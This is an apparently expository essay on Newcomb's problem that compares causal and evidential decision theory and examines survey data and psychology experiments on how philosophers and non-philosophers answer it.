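# What the lasting expert disagreement on Newcomb's problem shows about decision theory

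## Newcomb's problem, and what it would mean for the answer to be a skill or a value

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people ought to choose given their beliefs and desires. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A reliable predictor forecasts which of two ways a person will take money from a pair of boxes, and fills the boxes accordingly. The person then chooses, and two respectable principles of choice give opposite advice. Philosophers use the problem mainly as a test case for the dispute between causal decision theory (CDT), which judges an act by what one can expect it to cause, and evidential decision theory (EDT), which judges an act by how good an outcome one should expect on learning that one does it.

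Experts have not agreed on an answer to Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes is the more popular answer, narrowly among philosophers in general and by a wide margin among specialists in decision theory, but many AI-safety researchers reject the theory that recommends it. Such a long disagreement among people who know each other's arguments could mean that one camp is making a mistake, or that there is no mistake to make and the camps differ in something closer to values.

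### The choice

One box holds $1,000. A second box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the second box or both boxes. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has already predicted yours. If it predicted that you would take only the second box, it put $1 million there. If it predicted that you would take both, or that you would leave the choice to chance, such as by flipping a coin, it left the second box empty. The contents can no longer change, and you know all of this.

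Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original. Later versions usually make the $1,000 box transparent, which does not change the problem's structure. Taking only the opaque box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing.

Nozick had tried the problem on friends and students. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection with that title, quotes Nozick's report that the right choice was "perfectly clear and obvious" to almost everyone, yet people seemed to "divide almost evenly", with each half thinking the other was being silly. This is odd because people who find a puzzle hard tend to know that they do, and hardly anyone thought this one was hard.

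In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) lists conditions that most writers assume and that rule out some easy ways to avoid the problem. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. You have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. If you did all your thinking beforehand, it might influence the prediction, and CDT and EDT would no longer conflict. You care only about the money you get from this one choice, so you have no reputation to build for a later round.

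### The two calculations

Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Suppose also that each extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last. EDT weighs each outcome by how likely it is given that you perform the act:

- One box: R × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000, which comes to $1,001,000 − R × $1,000,000

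One-boxing has the higher value when R is above 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin is enough. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. In general, the threshold is one half of (1 + small prize ÷ large prize), which is close to one half here because the million is so much larger than the thousand. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's 1974 column in *Scientific American*, included Nozick's comments on the letters that readers had sent about the puzzle. Many of the one-boxers among those readers had done this calculation and saw no problem at all.

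CDT starts from the fact that your choice has no effect on what is in the box. Let p be your credence, meaning your degree of belief, that the million is there. Because neither act can change the contents, the same p goes into both lines:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by exactly $1,000 whatever the probability p that the million is there, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison. A person who fully expects to take both boxes will presumably set p close to zero and expect to leave with about $1,000, but two-boxing has the same advantage for them as for someone who is almost sure that the million is there.

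Someone who argues for taking both boxes expects to end up with only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both. Nozick made this point to correct many of the magazine's readers, who thought two-boxers believed they could outwit the predictor.

### When to trust dominance

Two-boxers can reach their answer without any probabilities, from the table of payoffs alone.

| | The being predicted one box | The being predicted both boxes |
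|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another when it is better in every possible state of the world, and choosing a dominated option looks foolish.

Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat his chance of passing as fixed, when studying would raise it.

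One-boxers think that two-boxers repeat the student's mistake. They can also remove the dominance by redrawing the table, as Schmidtz and Wright do, with columns labeled "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". Taking one box then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, taking both pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither choice is better in both columns. The problem and its payoffs are the same, so someone has to choose which table to reason from.

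A natural rule is to allow dominance only where the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act. By that rule the student must study and the chooser must take one box. Nozick proposed this rule in his original essay but gave it up because of a case like this. A man knows that one of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for the disease also inclines people towards scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer to be an academic, but he decides to play professional baseball because choosing an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's choice is evidence about who his father is but cannot affect it. Nozick concluded that dominance fails only where the act influences the state, as studying influences the exam, and in Newcomb's problem the act has no such influence.

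Nozick did not think that his own example forced the answer. He wrote that someone who presents a clear case as a parallel to a hard one must also explain why the hard one is less clear, and that the explanation must not contain a reason for deciding the two cases differently. He thought he could meet that demand. He put the same demand on the one-boxers, several of whom had written that the problem was equivalent to one in which you choose first and in the open. They had to explain why, if the two were equivalent, so many people find the open version easy but not the original.

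### News and efficacy

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce gives the standard terms for the two considerations that divide people on Newcomb's problem. An act is auspicious if doing it is a sign of good results, and efficacious if doing it helps to bring them about. He opens the book with a joke about a "patsy gene" that gives its carriers both an interest in decision theory and a talent for terrible choices. In the joke, research has shown that everyone who reads as far as page 3 has the gene. Stopping at page 2 would be auspicious, since it would be excellent evidence of not having the gene, but it would not remove the gene from anyone. Turning the page is efficacious, because page 3 is enjoyable and reading it does no harm.

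In symbols, where u(A, S) is the utility of doing act A in state S:

- News value: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)
- Efficacy value: U(A) = Σ P(S \ A) × u(A, S)

Each formula adds up the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability. P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability of the state given the act. P(S \ A) is Joyce's notation for how strongly the agent believes that the act would causally promote the state. In everyday decisions the two formulas rank options alike, because acts usually indicate good results by causing them. In Newcomb's problem the formulas give different results, because for the state in which the million is there, P(S | A) is R if you take one box and 1 − R if you take both, while P(S \ A) is p either way. A Newcomb-like problem is any choice in which an act is evidence about a state of the world that it does not cause.

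*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, an experimental study, illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which the reader wakes up after the choice with no memory of it. Even a convinced two-boxer may well hope to learn that he took one box, since that would mean he is almost certainly rich. Joyce accepts this and thinks it explains why people feel torn, but he holds that efficacy should take priority when the question is what to do. Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 theory is the classic statement of EDT, saw no real difference between preferring an act as news and preferring it as a choice. In his view, someone deliberating is not waiting to hear what happened, "for he makes the news".

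Mathematical proofs have not settled the choice between EDT and CDT. Decision theorists usually justify a formula for expected utility with a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose beliefs and preferences satisfy certain axioms will behave as if they were maximising expected utility as the formula defines it. EDT had an elegant theorem of this kind and CDT had nothing as good, until Joyce proved a general one that covers both. He concluded that nobody now had a purely formal reason to prefer either theory. He does not think the choice is a matter of taste, however, because he thinks CDT gives the right answers where the theories conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports more recent formal results, including a 2022 proof that only CDT maximises the expectation of an act's actual value and a 2024 proof that only CDT respects the value of information. An evidentialist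 can accept that such a proof is valid and still dispute how much the property it establishes should count.

Functional decision theory, an alternative to CDT and EDT that many AI-safety researchers favour, also recommends taking one box, but for different reasons than EDT.

### Four explanations of the disagreement

On the skill view, there is a correct way to choose in Newcomb-like problems, and better reasoners tend to find it. The student who refuses to study is the model case: he has made an error, someone can show it to him, and hardly anyone who has seen it goes on defending him. Neal writes in this spirit. He blames fifty-seven years without consensus on a failure to think about the problem concretely. Once a reader has a realistic predictor in view, one who works from statistical patterns and is right often enough for EDT to favour one box, he hopes it will be clear to everyone that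 taking both boxes is correct. (For a nearly perfect predictor, which he thinks would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts, he recommends one box.)

The value view holds that the choice between decision theories rests on basic commitments about choice itself, and that fully informed, competent reasoners can differ on these without error. One person cares about being someone for whom things can be expected to turn out well, while another cares about what this particular act will add. These commitments are distinct from how much a person values money. The political scientist William Riker suggested to *Scientific American* that people who choose differently merely attach different utilities to the sums. Nozick replied that such a difference would show up in choices among ordinary gambles, where one-boxers and two-boxers need not differ at all.

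The problem may instead be ill-posed, with no answer until somebody repairs it. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the puzzle for the magazine, 13 thought its conditions impossible or inconsistent, and some philosophers have said much the same. J. L. Mackie, whom Neal quotes, held that no conceivable situation fits everything people naturally take the problem to specify. In 1975 the philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out a more mundane difficulty, that "the predictor is highly accurate" has more than one meaning. Suppose that 95 people in 100 take both boxes and that the predictor forecasts two-boxing every time. It is right 95% of the time but has never foreseen a one-boxer, so even by EDT's calculation you should take both boxes. Neal fixes this by stipulating the same accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers, as the calculation above does.

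*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, falls somewhere between the value view and the claim that the problem is ill-posed. It lists eight things that "a better decision theory" might mean. If we ask what would happen if a miracle overrode the agent's nature at the moment of choice, CDT does better, because the predictor could not have foreseen the miracle. If we ask whether actual agents who tend to take one box do better than those who tend to take both, EDT does better. Which question to ask depends on what one wants a theory for, so the post compares the debate to arguments over the best programming language and contrasts it with a question like the structure of benzene.

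A reader's reply to the post describes the remaining possibility, that a right answer exists but is very hard to reach. Before modern chemistry, people had several ways of thinking about materials, each useful for something. They did not yet have the concepts for a far better account, so it might well have seemed to them that no account was best.

These four possibilities make different predictions about four kinds of evidence. In the table, "track records" means success on questions whose answers everybody accepts. These include what CDT recommends in a given case (a capability question), but not whether to follow CDT (an attitude question).

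| | Training | Argument | Track records | Independent groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Moves people towards one answer | People shown their error change their minds | Better reasoners lean the same way | Converge |
| Value | Makes positions clearer without favouring either | Each side understands the other and stays put | Do not predict which side a person takes | Differ with their starting commitments |
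| Ill-posed problem | More people ask for missing details | Disagreement shrinks once someone supplies the details | Predict agreement on repaired versions only | Differ in how they fill the gaps |
| Right answer, hard to reach | Little or erratic effect so far | Slow progress with dead ends | Weak guide, since easier problems need other abilities | May stay apart, or share a mistake |

The entries are tendencies, and no single observation is enough to choose between the rows. Agreement does not establish a fact, because people can agree through sharing values. If most teachers of decision theory favour two-boxing, and students who find it absurd leave to study something else, the specialists will end up mostly agreeing even if the value view is true. People can also disagree about questions that have answers, as the alchemists did, so division does not establish that there is no fact.

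Track records cannot provide an agreed score, because although one-boxers end up richer on average, two-boxers deny that this measures the quality of the choice. The remaining substitute is performance on capability questions, which test reasoning about decision theory and have answers both sides accept. If people who got better at these questions also moved towards the same theory, and this happened across groups that had learned the subject from different teachers, it would be strong evidence that answering Newcomb's problem is a skill. The evidence would be weaker if the groups had all started with the same idea of what a choice is for.

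## Surveys of professional philosophers

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, included Newcomb's problem in both of its surveys of philosophers, which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in November 2009 and in 2020. The results show the size of the two-box majority in each group. They also give some evidence on whether specialists favour two boxes because of what they have learned or because people who dislike two-boxing tend to avoid the field.

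### How the surveys worked

Bourget and Chalmers wanted to measure what philosophers believe instead of guessing. In *What do philosophers believe?* (2014), which reports the first survey, they point out that a philosopher who is wrong about her colleagues' views can write a worse article by her own standards.

According to PhilPapers, the 2009 survey had 3,226 respondents, including 829 graduate students and 1,803 people with a philosophy PhD or a faculty post. The headline results cover only the 931 respondents who were faculty members at 99 leading departments. The 2020 survey targeted a much broader group of 7,685 philosophers, according to PhilPapers' *Target Population*. About four-fifths were regular faculty in six English-speaking countries, and the rest worked elsewhere but published in English. Of the whole target group, 1,785 people (23%) responded.

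Everyone who took the 2020 survey saw 40 main questions. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the full text of this one as "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" The question didn't describe the boxes, the sums or the predictor, so people had to know the problem already. Of the 1,785 respondents, 714 skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with it, more than for any other main question.

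The short wording can also be read in more than one way. A philosopher may think that taking both boxes is rational and still suspect that she would take only one. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers raise this ambiguity about a different question, which asked whether people would enter the "experience machine", an imaginary device that supplies pleasant experiences. They wonder whether they should have asked if entering is rational. The Newcomb question also omits the predictor's accuracy, which matters to people like Neal, who takes both boxes with an ordinary predictor and one box with a nearly perfect one. Such people could choose "alternative answer" or "accept a combination of answers", but Bourget and Chalmers concede that not everyone noticed these options.

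### The results

In 2009, according to PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*, 292 of 931 faculty members (31.4%) accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 198 (21.3%) accepted or leaned towards one, and 441 (47.4%) fell under "other". PhilPapers' *The Survey questions* explains that "other" included people who were undecided, thought there was no fact of the matter, did not know the problem, or skipped the question. The 47.4% is therefore a poor measure of how many philosophers had considered the problem and rejected both answers.

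*Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a LessWrong post, quotes the 2009 results for two other groups. Of 217 philosophy undergraduates, 35 (16.1%) favoured two boxes and 40 (18.4%) favoured one. Of 31 specialists in decision theory, 19 favoured two boxes, 8 favoured one, and 4 gave another answer.

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 reports that 39.0% of the 1,071 respondents who knew the problem and answered favoured two-boxing, while 31.2% favoured one-boxing. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a summary also posted on LessWrong, gives figures for 48 specialists, of whom 73% (35 people) favoured two boxes and 21% (10 people) favoured one. The summary gives the gap as 58 percentage points, but the difference between its percentages is 52.

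Leaving out everyone who took neither side makes the groups easier to compare. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval for the two-box share, calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Group | Two boxes | One box | Two-box share of those who took a side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, 2009 | 35 | 40 | 47% | 36–58% |
| Faculty, 2009 | 292 | 198 | 60% | 55–64% |
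| Specialists, 2009 | 19 | 8 | 70% | 52–84% |
| All target respondents, 2020 | 418 | 334 | 56% | 52–59% |
| Specialists, 2020 | 35 | 10 | 78% | 64–87% |

When the shares are calculated from all 48 specialists in 2020, including those who took neither side, the interval is 59% to 83% for two-boxing and 12% to 34% for one-boxing. Two-boxers are therefore very likely a majority of specialists, but the size of the majority is uncertain. The calculation also assumes that respondents were a random sample of specialists, but they chose whether to reply. Their judgements are not independent either, since specialists read one another's papers and often share teachers.

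### Whether opinion changed between 2009 and 2020

The published percentages for one-boxing and two-boxing both rose between the surveys, which people switching sides could not have caused. Most of the rise probably comes from a change in the denominator. The 2009 percentages are shares of all 931 faculty members, including those who skipped the question or did not know the problem, while the 2020 percentages leave such people out. If the 714 people left out in 2020 are counted, two-boxing drops to 418 out of 1,785, or 23.4%. Two-boxing therefore seems to have risen by almost 8 percentage points since 2009 by one count and fallen by 8 by the other. Neither figure measures a change of opinion, because the 2020 survey also covered a much wider range of departments. PhilPapers warns readers not to compare these results with those of 2009.

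The answer options changed as well. In 2009, someone drawn to both answers could choose "accept both", which counted as "other". PhilPapers (2020) announced that respondents to the second survey could accept, reject or lean towards several answers to the same question. A person who endorses both answers now counts towards both totals, so both percentages can rise without anyone changing their mind. The effect is tiny for Newcomb's problem, where counting only people who endorsed a single answer lowers two-boxing from 39.0% to 38.5% and one-boxing from 31.2% to 30.7%.

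PhilPapers compares the two surveys fairly by counting only single answers and comparing results from comparable departments, the same departments or the same people. It recommends a measure called swing, which for a question with two answers is half the change in the gap between their shares. If more people learn about Newcomb's problem and both answers gain equally, the swing is zero.

*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives the closest comparison with the 2009 figures on Newcomb's problem, because it reports separately on 470 respondents from departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009. Of these, 43% favoured two boxes and 28% favoured one. Two-boxers were therefore about 61% of those who took a side, compared with 60% in 2009. With samples of this size, the estimated change could easily be off by 7 points in either direction. The split among specialists in these departments also changed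 little. Of their answers that took a side, 16 of 21 were for two boxes in 2020, compared with 19 of 27 in 2009.

Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe* lists six of the largest swings among people who took both surveys, including one towards non-classical logic and one away from the view that there is no free will. Newcomb's problem is not on the list. Some philosophers may have moved in each direction and cancelled one another out, but the overall balance seems to be about the same after eleven more years of argument.

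### Learning and selection

Among respondents who took a side in 2009, two-boxing rose with training, from 47% of undergraduates to 60% of faculty and 70% of specialists. The size of the difference between undergraduates and faculty is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 25 points, and the 27 specialists who took a side are too few to show that specialists differed from other faculty. The 2020 data are much stronger evidence that specialists differ. Of those who took a side, 78% of specialists chose two boxes, compared with 54% of everyone else, and chance is very unlikely to produce a difference that large.

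According to the skill view, one-boxing is a tempting mistake that study corrects. For study alone to explain the difference between undergraduates' and specialists' answers in 2009, a net 44% or so of one-boxers would have to give up one-boxing as they studied.

Selection could produce the same pattern without anyone changing their mind, if one-boxing students lose interest in the field or struggle to find a supervisor or a job in it. For selection to explain the whole pattern in 2009, a two-boxing student would have to be 2.7 times as likely as a one-boxing student to become a specialist. That effect is large but believable, since very few students become specialists in decision theory and small differences in interest could matter a lot. Selection could also have the opposite effect, if people enter the field to refute the majority view.

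Both calculations use the undergraduates of 2009 as a proxy for the specialists when they were undergraduates. The two groups belong to different generations, and more than half of the 217 undergraduates said they did not know the problem well enough to answer. Many faculty members may have formed their first opinion of it in a graduate seminar, in which case they neither switched sides nor entered the profession with a view.

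Results from other fields cast some doubt on the idea that specialist study makes the difference. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 48% of 62 social and political philosophers in the comparable departments favoured two boxes and 19% favoured one. Among those who took a side, about 71% favoured two boxes, not far below the 76% for specialists in the same departments, though most social and political philosophers presumably have little training in decision theory. This group is near the top of the summary's list, which is sorted by the size of the two-box lead, and groups often rank high on such a list partly by luck. Still, something other than specialist training can apparently produce a large two-box majority.

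Even if study moves people towards two-boxing, it may not be teaching them the right answer. Students often adopt their teachers' views, and what they read matters too. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* includes a guess that new graduate students would shift towards one-boxing if they read the computer science literature on program equilibrium, which studies games between programs that can read each other's code. It also expresses doubt that the shift would be large enough to turn a two-box majority of almost three to one into LessWrong's one-box majority of roughly nine to one. If the guess about the direction is right, though, the effect of training depends on what students read, and the two-box majority is partly a result of the reading they are assigned.

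The surveys cannot separate these explanations because they mostly compare different people at one time. One comparison does follow the people who took both surveys, but the faculty members among them were already established in 2009, after most of the learning and selection had happened.

A better study would ask students about Newcomb's problem before their first course in decision theory, again after it, and then for years, including those who left philosophy. If learning explains the two-boxing majority, students should move towards two-boxing whether or not they stay in the field. If selection explains it, individual answers should be fairly stable, and one-boxers should leave or specialise in something else more often than two-boxers.

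Such a study could also randomly assign students to teachers who disagree about the problem. If students merely defer to their teachers, each class should move towards its own teacher's view. If the arguments for two-boxing persuade students, those with one-boxing teachers should also move towards two-boxing, provided that their teachers present the arguments fairly. Adding capability questions would help test the skill view. If two-boxing is correct, then on that view the students who improve most on these questions should also move most towards two-boxing, whichever teacher they have.

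### Correlations with other views

If the choice between one box and two reflected a general temperament, a person's choice should correlate with their answers to many other philosophical questions. The surveys show some such correlations, but they are weak.

*Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* highlights a correlation in the 2009 survey between answers to Newcomb's problem and belief in God. Atheists tended to favour two boxes, and most theists who had an opinion favoured one. The correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two answers are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly, was 0.125 across 655 pairs of answers. A correlation of that size would rarely arise by chance in a single comparison, but each answer accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other, a share calculated by squaring the coefficient.

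Other pairs of views are much more strongly correlated. The strongest correlation in PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, at 0.562, is between moral realism (the view that there are moral facts) and cognitivism (the view that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false). This is unsurprising, because moral realists need moral judgements to be capable of truth. But even atheism and physicalism about the mind, which are logically independent, correlate at 0.393, about three times the correlation between atheism and two-boxing.

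Two-boxers were also more likely to be physicalists, and specialists in decision theory were more likely than faculty in general to be atheists and physicalists and to think free will is compatible with determinism. This could reflect a temperament that favours causal explanations and distrusts anything that sounds like magic. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly suggests that atheists and philosophers see themselves as rational and that one-boxing feels to them like magical thinking. Another commenter thinks that one-boxers submit to the predictor's power while two-boxers rely on their own, and so is not surprised that theists take one box. Both explanations were proposed after the result was known, and they fit it equally well.

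The 2020 data weaken the idea that one-boxers share a single temperament. When respondents are grouped by their answers to other survey questions, one-boxers equalled or outnumbered two-boxers in only 17 groups. They led by 112 to 100 among virtue ethicists, who put character at the centre of ethics, and by 84 to 67 among communitarians in political philosophy. They also led by 49 to 34 both among people who analyse knowledge as justified true belief and among people who think the meaning of most or all expressions depends on context. These groups have no obvious personality trait in common. They may contain more people with little connection to the parts of analytic philosophy where two-boxing is the standard view.

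Virtue ethics is the most suggestive case for the value view, because someone who cares mainly about being the right kind of person might well prefer to be the kind for whom the predictor leaves a million dollars. But 47% of the virtue ethicists who took a side chose two boxes, so the connection is weak at best. Weak correlations like these are evidence against the idea that the disagreement reflects a broad clash of temperaments. They are weaker evidence against the value view, because philosophers can share a basic commitment about what a choice should achieve and still disagree about God, knowledge or language.

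### Specialists who changed their minds

Individual cases can show what moved someone, which the survey totals cannot. Two of the best-known cases are Nozick and Jeffrey.

Nozick favoured taking both boxes in 1969, but in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) he gave weight to both causal and evidential reasoning. He was struck that people's confidence depends on the amounts of money involved. If the visible box holds only one dollar, many two-boxers begin to waver, although taking both boxes is still the right choice under CDT. Nozick concluded that few people are completely sure of either way of reasoning, and he thought their doubt was justified.

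Jeffrey's EDT recommended taking one box, and he came to think, because of Newcomb-like problems, that the theory needed repair. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision* he added the requirement that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it must still look best to someone who has finally decided on it. One-boxing isn't ratifiable, because someone who has settled on it expects the million to be in the opaque box and can see that taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more. Two-boxing is ratifiable, since a person who has settled on it expects the opaque box to be empty and still does better by taking both.

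Of the two, Jeffrey's revision supports the skill view more strongly, because counterexamples led a leading theorist to change a theory he had built. But he later gave up the requirement and came to doubt that Newcomb's problem describes a genuine decision.

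## Polls and experiments with people outside philosophy

People who have never studied decision theory might show how people answer Newcomb's problem before training or selection has any effect. Most early polls and experiments found clear majorities for taking one box. In 2024, however, a pair of experiments used almost the same story but found opposite majorities, which makes it doubtful that untrained answers express a settled view about rational choice.

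### Early majorities for one box

The first large count came from readers of *Scientific American*. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) recall Gardner saying that his second column on the problem brought in more mail than any other. Benford had worked with Newcomb, who told him he would take only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

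According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, 652 of Gardner's readers sent in their opinion, of whom 483 (74%) chose one box and 169 chose both. These figures are either slightly wrong or leave some readers out, because some of those who wrote in rejected the problem's conditions as impossible or inconsistent. People who write to a magazine about a puzzle are also not a random sample. These readers had just seen an argument for each side, so their letters partly reflected which argument they found more persuasive.

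MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants chose one box. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the share who one-box runs from 69% to 97%. It was also unclear whether the participants understood that their choice had no effect on the prediction. Under CDT, anyone who thinks it does should also take one box, because doing so would then help put the million there.

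Decision theory researchers Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls they could find. Outside professional philosophy, most results were closer to an even split, with one-boxing somewhat ahead, and the largest samples came closest to even.

### A computer as the predictor

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to remove any hint of the supernatural from Newcomb's problem. Their 40 participants first answered several dozen questions about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both competed. The researchers then offered them a final chance to earn points by choosing either Box B alone or both boxes, and told them that a program from MIT had already used their earlier answers to predict their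 choice.

Neal, who quotes the instructions, reports that Box A held 20 points and Box B might hold 250. Participants read that 92% of the people who had taken only Box B had found the points there, compared with 17% of those who had taken both boxes. Under EDT, taking only Box B was therefore worth 230 points and taking both was worth 62.5. Participants told the experimenter their choice before pressing a key to see the result, so that they would not suspect the program of changing its guess. Of the 40 participants, 26 (65%) took only Box B.

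Shafir and Tversky thought the one-boxers were making a mistake, based on answers to the Prisoner's Dilemma questions. Many participants competed when they knew the other player's choice, whether it was to compete or cooperate, but cooperated when they did not know it. This violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you would prefer an act whichever way an uncertain event turned out, you should prefer it before you find out. Shafir and Tversky suggested that one-boxers do the same thing. They called the thinking behind it quasi-magical because people act as if they could influence something already settled, even though they would not say they believe this.

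If that diagnosis is correct, it supports the skill view, since most untrained people would be making an error that someone could point out to them. But EDT also recommends taking both boxes when you can see what is in the opaque box and one box when you can't, because once you know the contents, your choice is no longer evidence about them. Someone who followed EDT consistently would therefore show the pattern that Shafir and Tversky regarded as a lapse.

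Neal doubts that the participants faced a real Newcomb's problem. The MIT program did not exist, only about a dollar was at stake, and the session took around 40 minutes, which left little time to think. He also discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Arif Ahmed that participants thought the program detected their initial inclination. A person who already knows his inclination would learn nothing more about the prediction from his final choice, so under EDT he should take both boxes. Neal sees little reason to think participants believed this. Any who did could have taken both boxes without favouring CDT.

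A real predictor would not have been hard to build. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time, though Neal warns that this is probably too high because they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* reports 73% accuracy in predicting people's choices from their mouse movements before they decided. With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, both figures are well above the 50.05% accuracy at which EDT starts to favour one box.

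### The reversal

Preston Greene, Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller and Michael Nielsen published *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* in 2024. They wanted to use larger samples than the earlier experiments had and to be sure that participants understood the story.

Their version, adapted from one by Joyce, replaces the boxes with a game show whose host offers you $1,000. Before the show, a machine predicted whether you would take it. If it predicted that you would refuse, $1 million went into your bank account; otherwise, nothing did. You can't check your balance before choosing. The machine has made two million predictions and has never been wrong. Refusing the $1,000 is equivalent to taking one box, and accepting it to taking both.

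In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people (84.8%) one-boxed by refusing the money. In the second, 61 of 92 (66.3%) accepted it. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference, because the 95% interval for the one-boxing rate is 76% to 91% in the first experiment and 25% to 44% in the second.

The researchers had changed three things. They added a sentence explaining that the machine bases its prediction on information it collects about you before you arrive. They also increased the number of comprehension questions from two to four. The first group answered how much money you would get if the machine correctly predicted a refusal or an acceptance, and the second group also answered for the cases where the machine is wrong. Finally, they recruited the first group through Amazon Mechanical Turk and the second through Prolific, two websites where people do small tasks for pay.

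Greene and colleagues think the extra questions mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had also described an ordinary predictor and still found that most people took one box. They suspect people tacitly treat any two things that go together very reliably as cause and effect. On this account, people refuse the $1,000 because they treat their refusal as the cause of the million. Thinking through what happens when the machine is wrong makes it clear that the money is either in the account or not, whatever they do.

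A one-boxer could argue that the questions in the second experiment may have made a wrong prediction seem much more likely than the story implies. The machine has made no errors in two million attempts, yet half of the questions were about errors, and one drew attention to the largest possible prize, $1,001,000. Greene and colleagues accept that the two questions in the first experiment may have steered people towards one box, and the four in the second could just as well have steered them towards two. Because all three changes were made at once, the experiments can't show how much each contributed. Varying them separately, with people from a single website, would show this, but not which set of questions is neutral.

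The researchers also excluded about 71% of recruits from each experiment, 244 of 343 in the first and 228 of 320 in the second. They dropped people who failed attention checks, did not follow instructions, or wrongly answered any comprehension question about this story or a second, unrelated one. Such screening makes sense for a confusing problem, but it makes the percentages a poor guide to what the public thinks. Depending on how the excluded people would have chosen, the two-boxing share among all 320 recruits in the second experiment could be anywhere from 19% to 90%.

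The screening may also have contributed to the reversal. To stay in the second experiment, participants had to say correctly what would happen if the machine were wrong. People who could not take that possibility seriously might have failed the question, and they would probably have been one-boxers. If so, the extra questions removed one-boxers from the sample as well as changing minds.

### What two-boxers hoped to hear

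After choosing, participants imagined waking up with no memory of their choice and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. The causal theorist's distinction between good news and a good choice might explain why two-boxers outside philosophy took the $1,000. If they shared that distinction, they should have hoped to learn that they had refused the money.

Most people who took the money showed no sign of the distinction. In the first experiment, 9 of 15 preferred to learn that they had taken the money, as did 56 of 61 in the second. One-boxers also preferred to learn that they had done what they chose, by 76 to 8 in the first experiment and 30 to 1 in the second.

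Greene and colleagues suggest that people lack the capacity to distinguish the two preferences, but the data don't show this. Participants had just said what they would do, so many may have wanted to be consistent or to hear that they had acted sensibly. Still, the result counts against the idea that ordinary two-boxers are implicitly causal decision theorists.

It also raises the possibility that many of them ignored the machine's record. Someone who thinks the million is equally likely to be in their account whatever they choose should take the $1,000 even under EDT, because taking it makes them $1,000 richer and is no evidence that the million is missing. They would give the causal theorist's answer without having to decide between CDT and EDT.

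The second story tested whether two-boxing comes from a more general tendency to dismiss the past, which would include the machine's prediction. It described a pill that causes days of pain or pleasure, and measured future bias, the preference for having pains in the past and pleasures in the future. In the first experiment, 40% of two-boxers and 36% of one-boxers were future-biased. In the second, the figures were 38% and 42%. Neither experiment gave evidence of a connection, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest one.

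### Real money and a control group

Unlike these studies, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) measured how many people gave up the smaller prize even when the predictor could not predict. In the main task, one box held $1 and the other held either $3 or nothing, and participants kept what they won. Some heard that an AI had predicted their choice, and others that a random device had decided what went in the second box. The researchers did not say how accurate the AI was, and no AI actually made predictions.

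In the first study, 41 of 100 people took one box when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 with the random device. In a second study of 601 people, the figures were 45% with the AI and 15% with the device. Some participants first chatted with the AI, which ended by saying it knew what they would do, but this made no detectable difference.

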